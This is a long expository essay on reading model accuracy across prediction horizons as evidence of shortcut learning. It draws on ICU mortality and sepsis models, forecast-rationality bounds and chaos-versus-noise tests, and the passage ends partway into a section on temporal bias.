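# Performance across prediction horizons as evidence of what a model has learned

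## What a prediction horizon is and what a curve over horizons might show

A prediction horizon is the time between making a prediction and the moment the prediction is about. A forecast made at noon for 6 p.m. has a horizon of six hours, or h = 6 h. Predictive models in medicine, weather forecasting and air-quality monitoring work at many horizons, and their accuracy usually changes with h. A graph of accuracy against h is the model's horizon profile. People mostly use these profiles to decide how far ahead a model is worth using. The profiles may also be evidence of what the model has learned, specifically whether its accuracy comes from the process it is supposed to predict or from some accident of the data.

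A single average can hide how performance varies across horizons. In *Robust Real-Time Mortality Prediction in the Intensive Care Unit*, Frost, Li and Harris (2024) trained one neural network design several times on the records of about 65,000 patients, changing only the training target. One version learned from whether each patient died within one day, and another from whether they died within three. A third used temporal-difference learning, in which the target is the model's own risk estimate a day or so later in the patient's stay. The researchers then scored every version on deaths within 1, 3, 7, 14 and 28 days. They used AUROC, the probability that a model gives a random patient who died a higher risk than a random patient who survived; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

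| Death within | One-day target | Three-day target | Temporal-difference target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.901 | 0.885 | 0.874 |
| 3 days | 0.844 | 0.840 | 0.841 |
| 7 days | 0.816 | 0.821 | 0.832 |
| 14 days | 0.800 | 0.809 | 0.838 |
| 28 days | 0.788 | 0.801 | 0.839 |
| Mean of the five | 0.830 | 0.831 | 0.845 |

The one-day version does better than the three-day version at the two shortest horizons and worse at the other three, but their averages are practically the same. Frost and colleagues did not test these two versions against each other, and some of the gaps are small enough to be noise. The curves for the one-day and temporal-difference versions also cross, with much larger gaps. The one-day version is 0.027 ahead at the shortest horizon and 0.051 behind at the longest.

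These horizons are windows that start immediately, so "death within 28 days" includes everyone who died on the first day. Other studies leave a gap between the prediction and the start of the window. *Actionwave* (Peng, Hobley and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for predictions from bedside monitors, uses T for the time of prediction, G for the gap and H for the length of the target window. The task is to predict whether an event falls between T + G and T + G + H. Lengthening either H or G gives a curve over horizons. A longer H adds later events to the target, while a longer G moves the whole window later.

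### Baselines and skill

Some horizons are simply harder than others, so forecasters often report skill, which is accuracy relative to a simple baseline at the same horizon:

$$\text{Skill}(h) = 1 - \frac{\text{error of the model at } h}{\text{error of the baseline at } h}$$

If the model misses tomorrow's temperature by three degrees on average and the baseline misses by four, skill is 0.25. Zero skill means the model is only as accurate as the baseline, and negative skill means it is less accurate.

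One common baseline is persistence, which predicts that nothing changes, so tomorrow will be as warm as today. It can be hard to beat. Joshi and Hauskrecht (2026), in *CVTA*, compared their forecaster of intensive-care measurements with persistence on a public dataset and found that persistence had only 21% more squared error than their model. Extending each patient's latest trend in a straight line had about eleven times the error of their model. The other usual baseline is climatology, which predicts the long-run average for the time of year. Persistence tends to be harder to beat at short horizons, and climatology at long ones.

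*Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting* (2026) advises against summarizing a skill curve only by the furthest horizon at which a model is still useful. In its forecasts of particulate pollution in the Spanish city of Elche, models with the same furthest useful horizon differed substantially in how consistently they beat persistence at shorter horizons.

### Reaching a distant horizon, and other meanings of the word

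In direct forecasting, a model predicts the target at horizon h in one step. The model is either trained for that horizon or takes the horizon as an input. Joshi and Hauskrecht's forecaster takes it as an input, adds it to the time since each last measurement, and outputs a value for the requested time. An autoregressive rollout instead repeatedly feeds a short-step model its own predictions. A ten-day weather forecast in six-hour steps takes forty passes, and the errors in each pass carry into the next.

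The choice between rollout and direct forecasting affects error even when the network stays the same. *Continuous Horizon Forecasting* (2026) compares the two approaches across four kinds of network. On monthly series from an old forecasting competition, rollout had a larger percentage error than standard direct forecasting with all four. Compared with a variant of direct forecasting in which the model is told the horizon, rollout did worse with three networks. It did slightly better with the fourth, but both methods had very large errors there. Two traditional statistical methods beat every network in the comparison.

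Which rollout lasts longer can also depend on whether the horizon is measured in days or in model steps. *Timestep-Conditioned Transformers for Global Weather Forecasting* (Levang, Bartolić and colleagues, 2026) describes a weather model from the company Salient whose step length the user can set. With 24-hour steps, its forecasts stayed better than climatology for about three months, or roughly 90 steps. With one-hour steps, they had fallen behind climatology by day ten, after some 240 steps.

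A prediction horizon, as defined above, is an elapsed time. Forecasters use "horizon" in this sense, though weather forecasters usually call it lead time. In medicine, lead time means how long an alarm came before an event or a clinician's action. Researchers who study AI agents, systems that carry out a task through a series of actions, often use "horizon" to mean the length of the task, in steps or in the time a person would need. In work on planning, it can mean the depth of a goal, which is the number of sub-goals an instruction chains together, as in "find the key, open the door, bring back the box". One of these measures can be large while another is small. An agent can take four hundred steps in ten minutes, a direct forecast can look thirty years ahead in one step, and a goal with three parts may need three actions or three hundred.

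### Being right for the wrong reason

The usual vocabulary for accidental success comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test data drawn in the same way as the training data but fails when conditions change. In the paper's toy example, a network learns to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars are always in the top right or bottom left and the moons are in the other two corners. The network scores well on new images of the same kind but drops to guessing when the shapes move, because it learned position. Rules based on shape or the number of white pixels would also have worked on the original kind of image, so tests on such images cannot show which of the three rules the network learned.

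Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, give the idea a formal definition. Split a model's input into a core part and a spurious part, and let y be the outcome. The spurious part earns its name if

$$z_{\text{spurious}} \not\perp_{\text{train}} y \mid z_{\text{core}} \quad\text{and}\quad z_{\text{spurious}} \perp_{\text{deploy}} y \mid z_{\text{core}}$$

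Once the core part is known, the spurious part still helps predict the outcome in the training data, but not where the model will be used. A model that relies on the spurious part has learned a shortcut.

In their own, unusually clear example, they trained a model to predict which of two search algorithms would do better on a mathematical problem. Both algorithms use only the order of the values they find, so stretching the values unevenly while keeping their order cannot change which one wins. But stretching them reduced the share of variance the model explained from 0.85 to 0.23, while a model restricted to features that stretching doesn't change stayed at 0.45. Much of the first model's apparent accuracy therefore came from information the algorithms never use.

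Under this definition, the shortcut doesn't have to be the more predictive feature. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) built artificial datasets that let them separately control how well a feature predicts the label and how easily a network can extract it. When a feature was easy enough to extract, networks relied on it more than on a more predictive one.

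The definition depends on where the model will be used, so the same input can be a shortcut for one purpose and a good input for another. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao et al., 2026) discusses the tests that doctors order when they suspect a patient is deteriorating. Such an order predicts deterioration well and is already in the record when the model runs, unlike ordinary label leakage, in which information from after the prediction time gets into the inputs. But a hospital that wants a warning before anyone is suspicious cannot rely on the order being in the record. The effect can be large. When evaluators dropped predictions made after the first evidence of treatment planning, the AUROC of an early version of the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial alarm, fell from 0.62 to 0.47.

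Sometimes a shortcut is unavoidable given the data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) mentions a skin-cancer model that relied on ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks may reflect things the surgeon knew that the photograph doesn't show, so the most accurate model on that data has to use them. The paper is mainly about a different problem, underspecification, in which one training procedure can return many models that are equally accurate on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. Which model it returns is more or less arbitrary, and two runs that differ only in their random seed can learn different shortcuts. The team found this problem in every application they examined, including a model that predicts kidney injury from hospital records.

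### From the curve to the strategy

When held-out accuracy cannot distinguish such models, the horizon profile is an attractive alternative because it often requires only scoring the same model again at several horizons. Different strategies draw on information that stays useful for different lengths of time. An order for a blood culture is mostly informative about the next day or so, whereas a patient's age is nearly as informative about next month as about tomorrow. A model that relies on the order should therefore perform very well at short horizons and get worse quickly, while a model that relies on age should be mediocre at every horizon. Someone who sees only the two curves might then be able to work out which model is which.

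A steep or flat curve does not by itself show that a model relies on a shortcut. Inferring a model's strategy from its curve is much riskier than predicting the curve from the strategy, because the cues behind shortcuts can stay predictive for very different lengths of time. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, in one case by a metal token on the scan, and combined that with the hospital's pneumonia rate. A patient's hospital does not change from hour to hour, so a forecasting model with the same habit would probably have a flat curve, while one that relied on doctors' orders would have a steep one. Legitimate signals vary just as much in how long they stay useful. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (Garg, Gergel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the fastest-growing errors in the atmosphere double in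 one and a half to two days, while sea temperature and soil moisture stay informative for weeks or months.

### Four rival explanations

Training method can change the shape of the curve even when the model has not learned a shortcut. The clearest controlled case is *GraphCast* (2022), a machine-learning weather model that its developers fine-tuned on rollouts of up to twelve steps. Variants trained on fewer steps tended to be more accurate at short horizons and less accurate at long ones. Levang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared a model trained only on one-hour steps with one trained on a mixture. The one-hour model was very slightly better for the first few steps, but its errors then grew much larger. Outside such experiments, it is harder to identify why two models' curves cross. Garg and colleagues compared ten AI weather models and found that FuXi overtakes FengWu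 between days 7 and 13, but the models differ in architecture, data and training method, and any of these could contribute to the crossing.

The way researchers measure accuracy can also produce a slope. Peng and colleagues point out that a longer forecast gap changes which patients are eligible, how many have enough follow-up and how common the outcome is. *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework* reports an AUROC for intensive-care deaths of 0.965 at the end of the stay, 0.938 six hours earlier and 0.789 seventy-two hours earlier. Only patients who stayed long enough count at the longer lead times, so part of that fall may come from comparing different patients. *Quantifying Protocol-Induced Uncertainty in Comparative Predictive-Model Evaluation* (2026) compared two ways of testing daily pollution forecasts, a single fixed test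 period and repeated forecasts from successive dates, and found that the choice between them mattered most at the one-day horizon.

A curve can also fall with h because of temporal distribution shift, a change over calendar time in the inputs, the outcomes or the relation between them. Suppose a hospital fits a model to data up to December and uses it on 1 January to predict outcomes for the next day and for July. If the hospital changes its intensive care admission rules in the spring, the July prediction becomes less accurate, while the next day's is unaffected. The same model might have predicted well six months ahead in a year when nothing changed.

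Finally, the target may be hard for any model to foresee. *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* tested one commercial risk score against several outcomes. The score's AUROC for mechanical ventilation fell from 0.848 at three hours to 0.677 at seventy-two, while its AUROC for death barely changed, from 0.863 to 0.868. Since the same score was used for both outcomes, the difference in slope cannot be a property of the model alone.

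## The curve to expect from a sound forecaster

For a fixed target, an optimal forecaster's expected error cannot fall as the horizon grows. This is the one firm constraint that theory places on a horizon profile, and it allows the curve to have almost any steepness.

A forecaster predicts Saturday's temperature on Monday and again on Friday. On Friday they know everything they knew on Monday, plus four more days of weather. If Monday's forecast were the better one, they could repeat it. So the best possible Friday forecast is at least as good as the best possible Monday forecast.

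To write this down, let $Y_t$ be the outcome at time $t$, let $\mathcal{F}_{t-h}$ be everything the forecaster knows $h$ steps earlier, and let $\ell$ be the loss, meaning the penalty for a wrong forecast (squared error, for example). The optimal forecast $\hat{Y}_{t|t-h}$ has the lowest expected loss of all forecasts that someone could compute from $\mathcal{F}_{t-h}$. Now take a short horizon $S$ and a long one $L$. Because information accumulates, $\mathcal{F}_{t-L}$ is contained in $\mathcal{F}_{t-S}$, so the older forecast is one of the options open to the forecaster at the later time. The optimal choice cannot be worse than an available option:

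$$E\left[\ell(Y_t, \hat{Y}_{t|t-S}) \mid \mathcal{F}_{t-S}\right] \le E\left[\ell(Y_t, \hat{Y}_{t|t-L}) \mid \mathcal{F}_{t-S}\right]$$

Averaging both sides over every situation the forecaster might be in gives the result:

$$E\left[\ell(Y_t, \hat{Y}_{t|t-S})\right] \le E\left[\ell(Y_t, \hat{Y}_{t|t-L})\right] \quad \text{for } S < L$$

The two sides are equal if no relevant information arrives in between. Forecasts of a fair coin toss are as good a week ahead as a minute ahead, so a sound forecaster can have a flat curve. The same argument applies to AUROC if the patients and the outcome stay the same, because yesterday's risk score is still available today.

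### A process whose curve is known exactly

In a simple autoregressive process, each value is a fixed fraction of the previous value plus fresh noise that nobody can foresee:

$$Y_t = 0.9\,Y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

Under squared error, the best forecast $h$ steps ahead is $0.9^h$ times the current value, and it explains $0.9^{2h}$ of the variance. The table gives errors as a share of the series' variance.

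| Horizon | Variance explained | Error of best forecast | Error of persistence | Skill against persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| 12 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 1.44 | 0.36 |

The error rises with the horizon, as it must. Skill against persistence also rises, because persistence gets worse faster than the best forecast does. Skill against climatology, which here equals the variance explained, falls from 0.81 to 0.08. The theorem therefore constrains the loss but not the skill, and whether a rising skill curve is a sign of trouble depends on the baseline.

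How steeply the curve falls depends on the process. With a coefficient of 0.5 instead of 0.9, the best forecast explains 25% of the variance at one step and 0.4% at four. With a coefficient of 0.99, it still explains 79% at twelve steps. Each of these forecasts is the best possible for its process, but someone who saw only the curves might mistake the steep drop at 0.5 for a flaw in what the model learned.

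The proof also holds for any source of information, good or bad. A hospital model that relies on doctors' test orders may be close to optimal on the hospital's own records, and its error would then rise with the horizon, consistent with the theorem.

### Turning the bound into a test

Economists have used the result to test whether forecasters are rational, meaning that they make the most of what they know. A measured curve varies by chance, so a small dip doesn't show that a forecaster is irrational. Patton and Timmermann (2011), in *Forecast Rationality Tests Based on Multi-Horizon Bounds*, took the difference in mean squared error between each horizon and the next shorter one. Their null hypothesis is that none of these differences is negative, and the test rejects it only if the dips, taken together, are too large to be plausibly due to chance.

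They derived several related bounds as well. For an optimal forecast under squared error, the variance of the outcome splits into two parts:

$$\text{Var}(Y_t) = \text{Var}(\hat{Y}_{t|t-h}) + \text{MSE}(h)$$

If the error grows with the horizon, the forecasts must vary less at longer horizons. A good long-range forecast stays close to the average because the forecaster has little reason to move away from it. Anyone can check this before the outcomes are known, but the check tests only whether the forecasts are consistent with one another. Patton and Timmermann point out that perfectly constructed forecasts of an unrelated artificial series would pass it.

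Another bound concerns revisions. If $d$ is the change between an older forecast and a newer one of the same outcome, then

$$\text{Var}(d) \le 2\,\text{Cov}(Y_t, d)$$

Revisions should move towards the outcome, and noise in them raises the left side without raising the right.

This revision test was much more sensitive than the test on the error curve in Patton and Timmermann's simulations with 100 observations. When they added the same amount of noise to the forecasts at every horizon, the revision test detected it roughly 70% to 99% of the time, while the error-curve test rarely did. When they made the noise grow with the horizon, the error-curve test had essentially no power. Extra error at long horizons makes the curve rise more steeply, and a sound forecaster's curve can also rise, so a forecaster can be very bad at long range and still produce a curve of the right general shape.

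They then applied the tests to the Greenbook, the forecasts that Federal Reserve staff prepare for the bank's policymakers. The data covered growth and two measures of inflation from 1981 to 2000, at horizons from the current quarter to five quarters ahead. Taken together, the tests rejected optimality for all three series. The rejections described in the paper for the main sample came from the related tests, not from the error curve itself. For one of the inflation measures, the GDP deflator, the forecasts varied more at longer horizons, whereas an optimal forecaster's would vary less.

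Fosten, Gutknecht and Pohle (2023), in *Testing Quantile Forecast Optimality*, extended the monotonicity test to quantile forecasts. A quantile forecast is a value that the outcome should fall below with a stated probability. Banks use these forecasts to estimate how much money they could lose on a bad day. The loss function is asymmetric. For a 5% quantile, a forecast one unit too high has a loss of 0.95, and a forecast one unit too low has a loss of 0.05. The nested-information argument applies unchanged, and their test statistic sums only the decreases in average loss as the horizon grows.

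### What a violation shows

If the error for the same target really is lower at a longer horizon, the forecaster is handling the shorter horizon badly. They could improve at once by reusing the older forecast, though finding out what went wrong takes more work.

Patton and Timmermann give an example in which the cause is a missing input. Suppose each value depends slightly on the previous one and strongly on the one before that:

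$$Y_t = 0.1\,Y_{t-1} + 0.8\,Y_{t-2} + \varepsilon_t$$

A forecaster fits a separate model for each horizon but gives each model only the latest value. As a share of the series' variance, the error is 0.75 for the one-step model and 0.28 for the two-step model. The two-step model does better because the series depends mostly on its value two steps earlier, which is that model's input. A model given the latest two values would have an error of about 0.27 at either horizon.

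This problem remains when the forecaster uses a single model throughout. When the one-step model takes its own predictions as input, the errors are 0.75 at one step and 0.64 at two, which still violates the bound. Direct forecasting and autoregressive rollout can therefore violate the bound for the same reason, and one cannot identify the missing input from the curve alone.

Other causes are more mundane. Fosten and colleagues mention forecasters who use different models for short and long horizons, or who leave a relevant variable out of the short-horizon model. Estimation error can also cause a model fitted to limited data to violate the bound, even if the model's form is right.

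Sometimes the forecaster was answering a different question from the one the test assumes. Central bank forecasts often take a particular path for interest rates as given, so they may not be the bank's best guess. People also differ in what they mean by a forecast. *Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency* (Dimitriadis, Patton and Schmidt, 2019) applied a different kind of rationality test to nearly 4,000 survey answers about future earnings. The answers failed when treated as averages or medians but passed when treated as the most likely outcome. Scoring such forecasts by squared error could produce a violation that has little to do with how well people understood their prospects.

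### Harmless exceptions

All of this assumes the target is the same at every horizon. In practice it often changes, and then even a perfect forecaster's error can fall as the horizon lengthens.

Averaging is one way this happens, because an average over a later period can be easier to predict than tomorrow's value. Suppose a daily measurement is the sum of a steady level, which differs between cases and is known to the forecaster, and independent daily noise with the same variance as the level. The forecaster can explain half the variance of tomorrow's value. Averaging over a week cancels most of the noise, so the forecaster can explain seven eighths of the variance of a weekly average, even if that week is a month away.

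Cumulative windows, such as "death within $h$ days", have a similar effect. Take a patient whose risk of dying is 10% on each day they are still alive, and a forecaster who knows this exactly. The probability of death is 0.10 within one day, 0.52 within seven and 0.95 within twenty-eight. The expected squared error of those forecasts is 0.09, 0.25 and 0.05. The error rises and then falls because the forecaster is nearly sure that the patient will die within twenty-eight days but very unsure whether they will die within the first seven. Similarly, the temporal-difference model of Frost and colleagues has a slightly higher AUROC for death within twenty-eight days than for death within seven. These are different targets, so a sound forecaster can do better on the longer window.

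The third exception arises when the forecasts at different horizons cover different cases, because the cases at one horizon may be harder than those at another, even with the same kind of target. Patton and Timmermann give the example of the fall in American economic volatility around 1984. For a forecaster working in 1982, growth in 1983 could well have been harder to predict than growth in 1985, although it was two years closer. To avoid this problem, they fix the date of the outcome and vary the date of the forecast.

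Something like this may have happened in their own data. The main Greenbook sample had 79 quarters. A larger sample of 89 added ten quarters with incomplete sets of forecasts, with short-horizon forecasts from the start of the period, when inflation was volatile, and long-horizon forecasts from the end. Adding these quarters changed which tests failed. The error curve for consumer price inflation now violated the bound significantly, and three of the five rejections for the GDP deflator disappeared.

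### Chaos and the shape of the decay

The theorem determines only the direction of the curve, so anything more we learn from the curve has to come from its shape. One of the oldest attempts to use the shape comes from the study of chaos, where a system follows a fixed rule with no randomness, but tiny differences in the starting point grow until the forecast is useless.

Robert May, in *Necessity and Chance*, the text of a 1994 lecture, gives the basic arithmetic. Two trajectories start a small distance $\varepsilon$ apart. After $h$ steps the distance between them is, on average, about

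$$\varepsilon\, e^{\lambda h}$$

where $\lambda$ is the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which the system stretches small differences. If $\lambda$ is positive, the system is chaotic and prediction becomes hopeless after roughly $\ln(1/\varepsilon)/\lambda$ steps. The rule $x_{t+1} = 4x_t(1-x_t)$, for example, has $\lambda = \ln 2$, so errors double at each step. A starting error of one in a thousand leaves about ten useful steps. Measuring a thousand times more precisely buys only another ten. For the fastest-growing errors in the atmosphere, $\lambda$ is about 0.35 to 0.46 per day.

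In a chaotic system with good measurements, the error starts close to zero, grows faster and faster, and levels off once it is as large as the system's normal variation. In the autoregressive process, the error increases most at the first step. Even a perfect measurement of the present would not reduce that increase, because the noise that causes it has not happened yet.

Sugihara and May (1990) proposed using the decay of forecast accuracy to tell whether the irregularity in a series comes from chaos or measurement noise. Their technique was related to that of Farmer and Sidorowich (1987), who in *Predicting Chaotic Time Series* had already forecast chaotic data by learning the system's rule from nearby past states, and had worked out an error estimate.

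Their method describes the present by a short run of recent values, such as the last seven or eight readings. It finds the most similar past runs, follows each forward by $h$ steps, and averages the values they reached, giving more weight to closer matches. Repeating this for many starting points gives a correlation between forecasts and outcomes at each horizon. If the series is a regular cycle plus independent measurement errors, the correlation stays roughly flat, because the errors reduce the accuracy of a forecast for next month as much as one for next year. If the series is chaotic, the correlation starts high and drops as the horizon grows. The method could predict the next step or two of the rule above with a correlation of 0.89, although standard linear tests cannot distinguish the rule's output, suitably transformed, from pure noise.

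The measles results were more puzzling because the curve depended on how coarsely the cases were added up. For monthly cases across England and Wales between 1948 and 1966, it was fairly flat, which suggested a cycle plus noise. For Birmingham alone it fell, as it would under chaos, and London was somewhere in between. May's explanation is that each city had its own irregular but partly predictable epidemics, and adding the cities together averaged out the irregularities.

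### Why a falling curve was not enough

But accuracy can fall with the horizon for many reasons. The autoregressive process above contains no chaos, yet the correlation between its best forecasts and the outcomes drops from 0.90 at one step to 0.28 at twelve. May acknowledged that short series make it hard to separate chaos from noise that carries over from one moment to the next.

Ellner, Gallant and Theiler, in *Detecting nonlinearity and chaos in epidemic data*, made the objection more forcefully. A misreported case count affects only the data, but a cold spell or a teachers' strike changes how the disease spreads, and the change carries forward. Such disturbances ruin long-range forecasts, as chaos does, so in their view the method generally cannot distinguish the two. They estimated the Lyapunov exponent by other means, with models that allowed for random shocks and for the time of year.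 By these estimates, epidemics were stable, though often close to the boundary with chaos. Ten of their twelve measles series showed signs of nonlinear dynamics on at least one test, so the data had real structure, but that structure was not good evidence of chaos.

The forecasting method also affects the curve. *Deterministic uncertainty* describes a fully deterministic system on which a very simple predictor became more accurate as the horizon grew, and then alternated between better and worse. If the target's difficulty was the same throughout, the monotonicity result implies that an optimal forecaster could not have produced that curve, so the curve reflects the predictor at least as much as the system.

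Forecast error grows with time in both chaos and one important class of autocorrelated noise, so researchers looked for something more specific than a decline in accuracy. Tsonis and Elsner (1992), in *Nonlinear prediction as a way of distinguishing chaos from random fractal sequences*, used the way the error scales with time to tell the two apart. Ellner and Turchin (1995), in *Chaos in a Noisy World*, questioned whether a system has to be either chaotic or noisy. Real ecological systems have both internal dynamics and outside shocks, which chaotic systems amplify and other systems dampen. For most real data, I find it more useful to ask whether a system amplifies or dampens shocks, because it can be both noisy and chaotic.

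The newest proposal does not use the curve. Choi, Chanu and Park (2026), in *Learning a quantitative criterion for distinguishing chaos from noise*, note that earlier researchers studied how accuracy declines over horizons because accuracy at a single step can mislead. Slowly varying noise is easy to predict one step ahead, since the next value resembles the current one. Predicting each change from the previous change avoids that problem, but successive changes share the value between them, so even pure noise looks partly predictable. They therefore train a small recurrent network to predict a change that starts one step later, $x_{t+2} - x_{t+1}$, from the current value $x_t$. The squared correlation between predicted and actual changes was close to 1 on seven simulated chaotic systems and stayed below about 0.1 on six kinds of simulated noise, including strongly autocorrelated ones. Results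 on real recordings were less clear-cut, with lower scores for a coarsely measured electronic circuit and for the tremor of a patient with Parkinson's disease.

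## Measuring accuracy at each horizon

The monotonicity result assumes the same target and the same cases at every horizon, but hospital records rarely supply either. Before drawing a horizon profile, researchers have to decide what counts as the event, when it began, which predictions to score and which patients to use for comparison. These decisions can change the same model's AUROC by 0.1 or more.

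Sepsis, a life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to infection, is a good example of the problem. No single test identifies when it starts, so researchers infer the onset time from the records in different ways.

### The target and its starting time

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, scored one model against three definitions of sepsis. The model was the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model. A Massachusetts hospital group had trained it on the group's own records and then run it silently during 198,494 hospital visits.

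| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUROC per visit | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 2.9% | 0.89 | 3.4 h |
| SEP-1 | US hospital quality reporting | 1.2% | 0.94 | 4.5 h |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public-health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 1.4 h |

The hospitals had trained the model on Sepsis-3, but it did best on SEP-1. The definition of sepsis determines which patients count as cases, which can raise or lower the whole curve, and when onset occurs, which shifts the curve sideways. Suppose a doctor orders a blood culture at 10:00 and the patient's organs show signs of failing at 14:00. In this study, onset could be 10:00 under Sepsis-3 and 14:00 under SEP-1. The model's 8:00 score would then count as a two-hour prediction under Sepsis-3 and a six-hour prediction under SEP-1.

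Studies that use Sepsis-3 can still differ on when sepsis begins. Dutta and colleagues dated onset from the first culture or antibiotic, while *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues, 2026) dated it from when the records showed organ function getting worse.

### Cumulative windows and fixed horizons

The next choice is whether each horizon is a point in time or a window from the time of prediction to that point. Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues (2026) used windows in *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer*. Their model reads routine blood tests from patients with multiple myeloma or ovarian cancer and predicts complications over the next two years. They scored it at horizons from 10 to 730 days, counting a patient as a case if the complication was diagnosed at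 any time up to that day.

Early diagnoses stay in the target at every later horizon, which flattens the curve. If the comparison patients stay the same, the cumulative AUROC is a weighted average of the figures for early and late cases:

$$A_{0\text{–}730} = w\,A_{0\text{–}90} + (1-w)\,A_{91\text{–}730}$$

where $w$ is the share of cases diagnosed in the first 90 days. Say 100 patients fall ill in that time and the model reaches 0.80 on them, while 300 fall ill later and it reaches only 0.60. The cumulative curve falls from 0.80 to 0.65, and the 0.60 never appears on it.

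In practice, the comparison patients also change with the horizon. Someone diagnosed on day 400 is a comparison patient at the 90-day horizon and a case at 730 days.

Lübberstedt and colleagues found that performance declined slightly for all complications together, from 0.682 at 10 days to 0.644 at 730 days. It fell faster for cardiovascular disease, from 0.787 to 0.682, while for kidney disease it was still 0.741 at two years. These are the right numbers for a doctor who wants to know who will fall ill within two years, but they don't show how well the model predicts an illness that begins in the second year. To measure that, an evaluator would leave out everyone diagnosed in the first year and count only later diagnoses as cases.

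### Which predictions to score

A hospital model typically produces a new score every hour or every 15 minutes, so one patient can have hundreds of scores. Do and colleagues compared three common ways of using them. Let $s_t$ be the score at hour $t$, $t^*$ the hour when sepsis starts, and $h$ the horizon.

- Fixed-horizon evaluation takes one score per patient, $s_{t^*-h}$.
- Peak-score evaluation takes each patient's highest score before onset, $\max_{t<t^*} s_t$.
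- Continuous evaluation takes every score before onset and labels it positive if sepsis starts within the next $h$ hours.

The table shows some of the hourly scores for two invented patients, including each patient's highest. Patient A develops sepsis 20 hours after admission. Patient B never develops sepsis and goes home after 60 hours.

| Hours since admission | 2 | 8 | 14 | 19 | 40 | 54 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
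| Patient A | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.55 | – | – |
| Patient B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

With a fixed horizon of six hours, A's score is 0.30, from hour 14. B has no onset, but if the evaluator counts back from discharge instead, B's score is 0.05, from hour 54, and the model ranks the two patients correctly. Peak-score evaluation compares A's 0.55 with B's 0.60, so the model ranks them incorrectly. Continuous evaluation labels A's hours 14 to 19 positive, and A's earlier hours and B's whole stay negative. The AUROC is then the chance that a random positive hour scores higher than a random negative one. Do and colleagues weighted the hours so that patients with long stays did not dominate.

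Onset matching is another way to give B an endpoint. The evaluator pairs B at random with a septic patient whose onset came no later than B's discharge, and uses that patient's onset time for B. If that patient is A, B's endpoint is hour 20. Fixed-horizon evaluation then compares the two patients at hour 14, where A scores 0.30 and B scores 0.35, so the model ranks them incorrectly. Peak-score evaluation compares 0.55 for A with 0.35 for B, so the model ranks them correctly. Matching reverses both results without changing the model's scores.

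### One model in Boston and Berlin

Do and colleagues saw the same two effects in real patients. They applied neural networks trained on intensive-care records from Boston, unchanged, to 40,132 admissions to eight intensive care units in Berlin. The networks predicted every hour whether sepsis would begin within six hours. Of the Berlin admissions, 4,134 involved sepsis.

| Evaluation | Boston test set, unmatched | Berlin, unmatched | Effect of matching, Boston | Effect of matching, Berlin |
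|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous, 6 h | 0.84 | 0.67 | −0.06 | Minimal |
| Fixed horizon, 6 h | Slightly above 0.84 | 0.61 | −0.14 | Minimal |
| Peak score, whole stay | Below 0.84 | About 0.67 | +0.04 | +0.08 |

The drop of 0.14 occurs because the task is easier without matching. In that case, the evaluator scores comparison patients shortly before they leave intensive care, when most of them have recovered. Do and colleagues found that these patients' predicted risk declined markedly as discharge approached. A model can therefore do well by recognising people who are about to leave, which is much easier than recognising early sepsis.

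Matching also makes the model seem to transfer better between sites. Under continuous evaluation, the performance gap between Boston and Berlin is 0.17 without matching and 0.11 with it. Some of the remaining gap may come from how infection was defined. The Berlin records had no culture results, so the researchers inferred infection from at least three days of antibiotics.

The ranking of models can also change. The neural networks usually outperformed a logistic regression, a much simpler method, but in Berlin the logistic regression performed best under fixed-horizon evaluation without matching.

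Do and colleagues prefer continuous evaluation without matching, because a real alarm monitors every patient until discharge. This is right for estimating how an alarm would perform on the ward, but matching is more useful for finding out what a model has learned, since it removes the easy comparisons with patients about to leave.

They also plotted accuracy at horizons from 1 to 100 hours. In Boston, the AUROC one hour ahead was 0.92 with a fixed horizon and 0.87 under continuous evaluation, and accuracy generally declined at longer horizons. Matching affected both the height and the shape of the curve. In Berlin, matching made little difference to the fixed-horizon result at six hours but lowered it at most other horizons.

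The longest horizon, 100 hours, served as a negative control, a test the model should fail. Signs of sepsis are unlikely to be present four days early, so a model that still does well there is probably picking up something else. The AUROC dropped towards chance in Berlin but stayed elevated in Boston, where Do and colleagues suggest that the model may have overfitted to general signs of illness or to that hospital's practices. This is plausible, partly because the inputs included flags for missing measurements, and these can reflect which tests a hospital tends to order. The Boston result is a good reason to test for a shortcut, but it could also come from a different mix of patients, since the 100-hour point includes only people who spent more than four days in intensive care.

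### Counting back from an event nobody has seen yet

Even with matching, fixed-horizon evaluation has another problem, because nobody on a ward knows that a patient is exactly six hours from sepsis. Yuan, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues (2021) showed how much this can matter in *Temporal bias in case-control design*, where they predicted childbirth from insurance claims.

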